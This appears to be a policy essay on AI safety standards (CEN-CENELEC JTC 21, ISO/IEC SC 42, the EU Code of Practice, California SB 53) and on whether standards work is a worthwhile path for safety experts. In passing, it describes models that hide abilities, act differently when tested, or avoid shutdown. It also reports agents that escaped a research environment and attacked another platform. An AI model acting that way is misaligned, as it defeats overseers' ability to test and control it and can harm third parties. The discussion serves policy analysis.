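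The May 2026 draft contains far less than these plans suggested. Annex A gives five pages of example hazards, scenarios and harms, and its title doesn't mention measures. The annex is informative, so providers can ignore the examples. No public document links any of them to the AI Standards Lab.

The shorter list has ordinary explanations. The lab's catalogue covers general-purpose AI, while the standard is for high-risk systems. Countries also have to agree on the text, and a long list of AI risks would soon go out of date. Even so, the annex may have some effect, because providers have to identify reasonably foreseeable risks and would struggle to argue that a hazard listed in the standard was unforeseeable.

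The draft's definition of "state of the art" could matter more than the annex. The draft defines the term as what people currently accept as good practice, and a note adds that this doesn't necessarily include research at an experimental stage. Tests of whether a model hides its abilities or behaves differently when it detects an evaluation could count as experimental, which would let a provider leave them out even if many researchers considered them important. AI safety researchers can change a test's status over time by developing it until several laboratories use it routinely.

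### Systems that nobody can show to be safe

In an online discussion about AI safety standards, someone objected that experts disagree about what evidence would show a powerful system to be safe. Holtman, who was on JTC 21 at the time, replied, "Deciding not to agree is always an option." He explained that if the experts accept no method of showing that a system is safe enough, the system cannot comply with the standard. He thought the most unpredictable systems would be the easiest cases, because experts would soon agree that no method works for them.

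This would be a powerful safeguard if companies had to follow the standard. Holtman acknowledged that the Act lets them comply in other ways, but argued that they would still face some expert scrutiny. That may be optimistic for most Annex III uses, where the provider assesses its own system, so the only experts who examine it before release could be the provider's employees.

The risk management draft also differs from the kind of standard he described. Providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to show that they met them, taking account of the state of the art, so the committee doesn't have to agree that a particular system can be safe.

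Holtman's later writing is closer to what happened. In the guide *Standard Setting* (2022, updated July 2025), Pouget, Holtman and Emborg compared AI with food safety, where a standard can limit the amount of lead in a product. They thought similar numerical limits were unlikely for high-risk AI, because the systems are too varied and the field has too little experience. A standard could instead specify to whom a risk must be acceptable, which experts should judge it, and when to consult the people affected.

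The draft follows some of this advice. It has clauses on how to set criteria for acceptable risk, and it defines consultation and "proxies", the people or organisations, such as charities, that represent those likely to be affected. Pouget and colleagues also warn that a working group may leave out very controversial material. The finished standard may then cover less than the Commission requested, and providers would get no presumption of conformity on the missing subjects.

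### SaferAI's drafting posts

SaferAI, a French non-profit, shows that a small safety organisation can take a leading role in drafting standards. Its head of standardisation, James Gealy, is co-project leader of JTC 21's risk management standard and editor of ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an SC 42 project on testing language models, according to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He previously spent fifteen years in the space industry, where his work included testing and launching supply craft for the International Space Station, experience that suits a standard based on product safety.

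ETUC reported in December 2025 that SaferAI attended JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen through national delegations. SaferAI therefore did not have to meet the membership conditions for a European liaison organisation.

As co-project leader, Gealy has a say in how the group answers comments and words its agreements, but the role doesn't show that he changed any particular clause. JTC 21 named another expert, Renaud di Francesco, as the standard's editor in August 2024, and the law had already defined risk. SaferAI is more likely to have influenced the detailed requirements for testing, risk control and acceptance criteria, but their wording isn't attributed to anyone.

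In April 2024, SaferAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together more than 50 people in Brussels to discuss the EU's planned code of practice for general-purpose models. Several civil society groups there wanted the code to set numerical limits on acceptable risk, as some other industries do. The final code let developers define their own criteria, and JTC 21's draft does the same for high-risk systems.

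SaferAI may have more room to add something new in ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. MLCommons, which also contributes to the project, says the specification will address how to assess the quality of prompt-based generative AI, including methods for evaluating safety. It could stop a company from describing a few hours of casual prompting as a proper red-team exercise. Another document would still need to specify which results should prevent a release. Without one, a developer could follow the test method carefully, find a dangerous ability and release the model anyway.

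### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, instead wrote a document to use alongside the existing standards. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) builds on the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894, which are general enough to cover almost any AI system. It adds practices for identifying, analysing and reducing the risks of general-purpose models, including events with "profound consequences".

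The researchers didn't need a committee's approval, so no company or country could remove a practice it disliked. They could also update the profile without waiting for a new edition of an ISO standard. A developer that already uses the NIST framework can add the profile to its existing procedures.

But the Berkeley profile didn't change the text of the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 23894, so a company can follow both and ignore everything the Berkeley researchers added. NIST's own profile for generative AI covers some of the same risks. This could reflect the Berkeley group's influence, but many other people were also asking for guidance on the same models. The Berkeley profile would have a clearer effect if a regulator, a large customer or a later NIST document required some of its practices.

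### Government safety institutes

Government institutes have the technical staff that many committees lack, and they can test models before their public release. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that they work on standards for several subjects, including safety thresholds for the most advanced models, incident response plans, and shared methods for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. These were proposals in 2024, and the paper doesn't claim that institutes had already written such standards.

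Since then the American institute, now NIST's centre for testing advanced models, has contributed mainly through its own guidance. Of these documents, its November 2026 draft on uplift is the closest to a test method for catastrophic misuse, but the finished version will be voluntary. SC 42 has a project on reporting AI incidents, which matches one of the paper's suggestions, but there is no public sign that an institute started it.

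An institute could help a committee more by sharing its test results along with its advice. For example, it could report how often two teams testing the same model reach the same conclusion. A working group needs this information before it can turn a research method into a requirement, and few independent experts have enough access to models to produce it.

### Where the most serious risks appear

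The table compares risks that AI safety researchers often discuss. The middle column covers ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 and ISO/IEC's technical specification on controllability, the three published texts most likely to contain relevant requirements.

| Risk | Specific coverage in published standards | Coverage in guidance, codes or drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A person can't stop or override an AI system | Controllability specification | JTC 21's human oversight draft; ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight |
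| A model tries to avoid oversight or shutdown | Apparently none | EU code of practice, under loss of control |
| A model helps someone make biological or chemical weapons | Apparently none | EU code of practice; NIST's generative AI profile and its November 2026 draft on uplift |
| A model helps someone carry out cyberattacks | Apparently none | EU code of practice; NIST's generative AI profile |
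| A high-risk system injures many people | General duties in EN 18286 | JTC 21's risk management draft |

SC 42 published the controllability specification by May 2024. It deals with how people observe an automated system and take control of it, which is useful for a factory robot or a system that manages a power grid. It wouldn't necessarily help with a model that behaves well during tests and then tries to avoid being switched off. The JRC wants the European standard on human oversight to require providers to test whether their oversight measures work, but those tests might also miss such a model if it recognised that it was being tested.

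Cybersecurity has a similar gap. JTC 21's cybersecurity draft is about protecting AI systems from attack. A model could meet such requirements and still be very good at attacking other people's computers.

These gaps exist in Europe mainly because of how the law divides the work. Hallensleben explained in his slides that JTC 21's standards deal with systems in high-risk uses, near the end of the supply chain, while the code of practice deals with general-purpose models, near the beginning. The code lists loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess. Safety researchers who wanted an official European document to name these risks therefore had more success with the code than with the standards. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models apply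 to providers whether or not they sign.

Both sets of rules apply when a company builds a high-risk system on someone else's model. If a bank uses a large language model to assess loan applications, the JRC expects the standards to cover the whole system, including the model. The bank or its supplier would have to consider whether the model could treat applicants unfairly or behave unpredictably. It probably wouldn't have to test whether the model can help design a pathogen, because that has nothing to do with assessing loans. Only the model's developer is likely to have to run that test, and no harmonised standard yet specifies how.

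## Whether standards work is a high-leverage path for AI safety

A safety-minded expert could spend several years trying to get a single test for dangerous abilities into a harmonised standard. She could instead spend those years building the test, advising a government or working on safety at a company that trains advanced models. Standards work is the better choice only if her effort changes what many companies do and that change prevents harm.

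### The case for standards work

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) recommends that AI researchers who want to influence rules around the world do so through international standards bodies. Experts on a standards committee write the text themselves, and anyone who wants to change it has to give technical reasons, whereas a legislature can ignore an expert's testimony.

International standards can spread widely. By 2017, organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for the information security standard ISO 27001. The environmental management standard ISO 14001 had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, even though certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. A World Trade Organization agreement also pushes governments to base their technical rules on international standards.

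One standard can also shape others. Cihon describes how the general standard on functional safety became the basis for separate standards on road vehicles and nuclear power plants. An expert who improves a clause in a general AI standard might later see it used in industries she has never worked in.

Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. According to *Technical governance*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the US export controls of October 2022 restricted AI chips above a certain performance threshold. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with one specification changed just enough to fall below it. A standards committee that defines "test" or "substantial change" badly can leave a similar gap.

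The guide recommends technical governance as a career because so few people in policy can do this work. It says even a bachelor's degree in computer science can be highly valued in Washington. It discusses standards through NIST and information security, but not the ISO or CEN-CENELEC committees. That could mean career advisers have overlooked the committees or consider other jobs more useful.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with AI safety researchers, a commenter on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* ("TAI" means transformative AI) recommended concentrating on CEN-CENELEC. The commenter reasoned that companies may use the AI Act's standards outside Europe even if other countries don't copy the Act.

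### The case against

Cihon's report also contains one of the best arguments against the path. Companies follow a Wi-Fi standard because their products would be useless without it, but they save money by ignoring a pollution standard unless a customer or regulator checks. The further a practice is from an ordinary sale, the harder it is to get companies to adopt a standard for it. Cihon therefore expected no standard for safety in basic AI research without a concerted effort by the AI community.

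A serious incident happened in that kind of setting in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The experimental models had no customers who could have asked for a certificate.

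The incident also shows how standards can give false assurance. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described a security programme "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards. Those standards cover the protection of information and privacy, so OpenAI could have followed them perfectly and still had agents that attacked someone else's computers. But a reader who saw four ISO numbers might have thought the company was managing safety well.

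A standard that covers the right subject can mislead people too if its requirements are weak. ISO 14001 spread good practice among middling companies, but Cihon points out that it did not solve the larger environmental problems. An AI standard could have the same limited effect and leave legislators believing they had dealt with the risk.

Another obstacle is that the science is unsettled. OpenAI sorts models into risk tiers in its framework, but describes its tiers for harmful manipulation and most of those for loss of control as exploratory. It also warns that a single round of testing shows only the minimum a model can do. If a leading developer expects to rewrite its own thresholds, a committee will find it hard to set thresholds that last five years.

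Industry may also resist strict standards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that laws on the most advanced AI tended to pass when they matched what companies already did, while stricter bills stalled. Standards committees where companies hold most of the seats are unlikely to adopt stricter rules than legislatures do.

Standards make it cheaper to build and sell AI across borders, which could speed up a race between developers. Cihon acknowledged this risk but thought enforceable safety standards and greater trust between developers could offset it. The worry is still reasonable because standards committees have so far produced more standards on management and terminology than on the safety of advanced models.

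### Do standards bind frontier developers?

The table compares the EU's rules for high-risk systems with the rules in Europe and California for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California, large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document with the details | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice | The developer's own safety framework |
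| Who writes it | JTC 21 | Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office | The developer |
| Effect of following it | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption | The developer meets its legal duty to keep to its framework |

In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was a more direct way to influence frontier developers than standards work. Drafting began in September 2024, and thirteen independent experts delivered the final version on 10 July 2025. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

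The AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest. According to the European Commission, participants met in four working groups over three rounds of drafting and could comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks. National bodies had no vote, so a chair could shape the text much more than a JTC 21 editor can, while each of the other participants was one of about a thousand. A small organisation that needed a month to write its comments would have missed the deadline.

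Industry groups mostly considered the final Code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had given in to technology companies too often, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the legal duties behind the Code for new models in August 2026 and will gain it for older models in August 2027.

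California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, mentions standards but doesn't require companies to follow them. According to AGORA's database copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards. A developer could probably meet this requirement by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and found little in it to use.

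The law has more force once a company makes a commitment, because the company must comply with its own framework, and this gives companies a reason to word their commitments carefully. OpenAI, for example, writes that its approach to frontier risks is "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, which commits it to very little. An expert who wants standards to matter in California should try to persuade developers to name specific clauses they will follow.

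Enforcement is weak even then. The California Assembly's analysis notes that legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that must publish a framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the US advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The caption of California's November 2026 complaint against OpenAI cited laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

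Two smaller provisions allow standards to influence the law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, taking account of widely accepted standards. The state may also let developers report safety incidents under a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if its requirements are at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option breaks the state law if it doesn't meet the federal requirements. NIST guidance on incident reporting could become binding in this way, so a comment on such guidance might affect frontier developers more than years of work on a general management standard.

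Companies prefer to keep the details flexible. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it lets developers choose how to implement their safety measures, and it wants standards to stay light and adapt as better practices emerge. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as a framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. This flexibility is sensible while the science is changing quickly, but it also lets the companies decide what counts as good practice.

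AI developers have become more involved in standards work. In 2019, Cihon found leading AI labs "conspicuously absent" from it. In 2026, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* said that the company takes part in SC 42 and NIST's consortium. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can use. Developers are more likely to follow standards they helped write, but they can also use their seats to keep the requirements close to what they already do.

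### Can a standard arrive in time?

| Document | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Commission's first request, May 2023 | Citation, October 2026 | 41 months |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | First public questions, July 2021 | Publication, January 2023 | 18 months |
| EU Code of Practice | Drafting, September 2024 | Final version, July 2025 | 10 months |
| SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | Enactment, September 2025 | 9 months |

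A project that SC 42 registers in January 2027 has until January 2030 to reach the approval stage. AI tools may help experts draft faster, but they don't shorten the fixed periods for comments and votes.

Some forecasters expect the most important changes in AI much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

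The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. The forecasters published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. Their simple models give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Other forecasts are a little slower. Mowshowitz (2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The article also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*).

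These dates can move quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that one forecaster's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved in three months from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Under any of these forecasts, an SC 42 project that starts now is likely to finish too late to influence how companies build the first superhuman AI researcher. Experts can still influence documents that are nearly finished, such as NIST's draft on uplift. A newcomer who needs 18 months to learn how a committee works won't help it much before mid-2028.

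Standards that are slow to develop could still matter if governments or companies slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Countries that sign it would need common definitions and ways of measuring AI systems. Cihon notes that the main treaty on safety at sea refers to ISO standards, and that a future AI agency could adopt existing standards in the same way. An expert who expects a slowdown therefore has a much better reason to join SC 42 than one who expects a race to continue.

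AI timelines also matter less for standards covering ordinary high-risk systems. A hiring tool can reject applicants unfairly in 2028 whether or not superhuman AI researchers exist by then, unless AI has changed the economy so much that nobody uses such tools.

Mowshowitz argues that a good plan should work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later. For a standards expert, that could mean spending most of her time on documents due in the next year and a few days each quarter on a national committee.

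### Would somebody else have done the work?

Nobody has measured how much difference one expert makes compared with the person who would otherwise have taken part. The difference probably depends on which position the expert fills.

Ordinary working group seats usually aren't scarce. Unless a committee limits the number of experts from each country, a new expert can join without displacing anyone. If she doesn't join, probably nobody will make the proposal she would have made.

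A standards project needs only one or two editors. If an expert who cares about safety doesn't take the post, a company employee might, and that person could be just as skilled but less interested in strict safety requirements. The expert could therefore make a large difference by taking the post, even if she is only an average drafter.

A technical expert may make less difference in a paid job at a safety organisation, because the next applicant probably shares her goals and may be nearly as good. She could therefore do more good in a volunteer seat on a standards committee than in a more prestigious job, if she can afford to work unpaid.

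If technical people are scarce throughout AI policy, an expert's time is also valuable in the jobs she turns down to work on standards. The shortage that 80,000 Hours describes therefore doesn't settle whether standards work is the better choice.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the engineer in Leeds spends three years working for a clause that requires tests for dangerous misuse of high-risk systems. All the inputs below are invented:

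- The finished standard has a 10% chance of containing the clause if she takes part, and a 6% chance if the next candidate does.
- The standard reaches 2,000 AI systems.
- The clause causes the providers of 50% of those systems to run proper tests that they wouldn't otherwise have run.
- Proper tests prevent an average of 0.05 serious injuries per system.

The clause would prevent 2,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 50 injuries. Her 10% chance gives an expected five injuries prevented, and the next candidate's 6% chance gives three, so she adds two. At 50 days a year, she works 75 days for each additional injury prevented. The table changes one input at a time.

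| Change | Injuries prevented by her taking part |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The next candidate is equally good (10%) | 0 |
| The next candidate opposes the clause (2%) | 4 |
| The standard reaches 4,000 systems | 4 |
| Only 10% of systems get the extra tests | 0.4 |
| The tests are poor and make users overconfident, causing 0.01 extra injuries per system | −0.4 |

A technical expert who drafts a clause for an AI standard does less good if the standard covers fewer companies or fewer of them comply, and she adds nothing if an equally good expert would have taken her place. If the clause gives false assurance, she does harm, and she would do more harm if she were better at persuading the committee.

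The clauses most likely to be adopted often change companies' behaviour the least, because companies readily accept a clause that describes what they already do. An estimate of a clause's impact that assumes both easy adoption and a large change in behaviour is therefore suspect.

The "injuries prevented" figure is the hardest to find evidence for. Readers of Cihon's post *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, which presented the report to possible participants, asked for cases where standards had prevented harm. The commenter who recommended CEN-CENELEC also said it is hard to measure whether taking part in standards work is effective.

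Comparing two ways of preventing the same catastrophe is more useful than multiplying one path's chance of success by the number of possible deaths, which would make almost any path look worthwhile. In a comparison, the size of the catastrophe cancels out. Suppose a researcher wants frontier developers to run a better test for loss of control. She can propose it in SC 42, or develop it herself and persuade the companies directly. These inputs are also invented.

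| Input | SC 42 specification | Evaluation research |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance that the test succeeds, compared with the next candidate | 4% | 2% |
| Share of frontier development it reaches | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those developers that run it properly because of this work | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that it arrives in time | 30% | 80% |
| Product | 0.072% | 0.48% |

Research comes out nearly seven times better, even though the researcher is twice as likely to succeed in SC 42. If a law required developers to follow the specification and raised compliance to 50%, the product for SC 42 would be 0.36%, still below research. If the only change were more time, giving the specification an 80% chance of arriving soon enough, the product would be 0.19%.

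With both changes, the figure rises to 0.96%, which is better than research even if the research were certain to arrive in time. With these inputs, standards become the better path only if a law makes developers follow them and AI progresses slowly enough for them to be finished. Readers who disagree with the inputs can replace them, but should use the same catastrophe in both columns.

### How the other paths compare

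Evaluation research has the clearest record of influencing frontier developers. In 2023, METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, in which a company says what it will do if its models become dangerous. A developer first tried one that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. OpenAI credits both METR's proposal and ISO/IEC 42001 in its framework. SB 53 then required large developers to have safety frameworks, and CSIS found similar requirements in several other laws and bills.

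An idea from a small research group therefore reached companies within months and the law within about two years. The companies still write their own policies and can change them, a weakness that a good standard could fix. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares ways of setting standards by their responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. By those measures, research groups respond fastest, while a committee gives more countries and interests a say.

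People in government can influence which documents the law relies on. Staff at California's Department of Technology, for instance, help decide which standards count when the state updates its definitions. 80,000 Hours warns that government jobs pay much less than industry and can be insecure, and the rapid changes of director at NIST's testing centre suggest that the concern about insecurity is justified. Some American government jobs also require citizenship or a security clearance.

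A company safety team can act fastest. Its members may be able to stop a dangerous experiment the same day, and they can see models that no outside expert can test. According to 80,000 Hours, decisions inside these companies can affect what they release and what they tell regulators. But California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies before the Hugging Face attack. Someone considering such a job should ask who has the authority to stop a test and whether that person has ever used it.

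A researcher who can design new tests and expects superhuman AI within two years would probably do more good working mainly in evaluation research or on a company safety team than in standards work. She can still spend two or three days commenting on a NIST draft that covers her subject. An American who understands both AI and government may also do more good at a federal or state agency, particularly one about to update its rules.

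Standards work suits people who mainly want to reduce injuries or discrimination from high-risk systems, especially if they know a field such as medical devices or machinery. It also suits people who expect AI progress to slow down enough for international rules to catch up. The engineer in Leeds has a good reason to join BSI's committee if her bank will pay for her time, because she can keep her job and already knows how to test models. If she instead worked in frontier safety research and had to leave to join the committee, she should probably stay.
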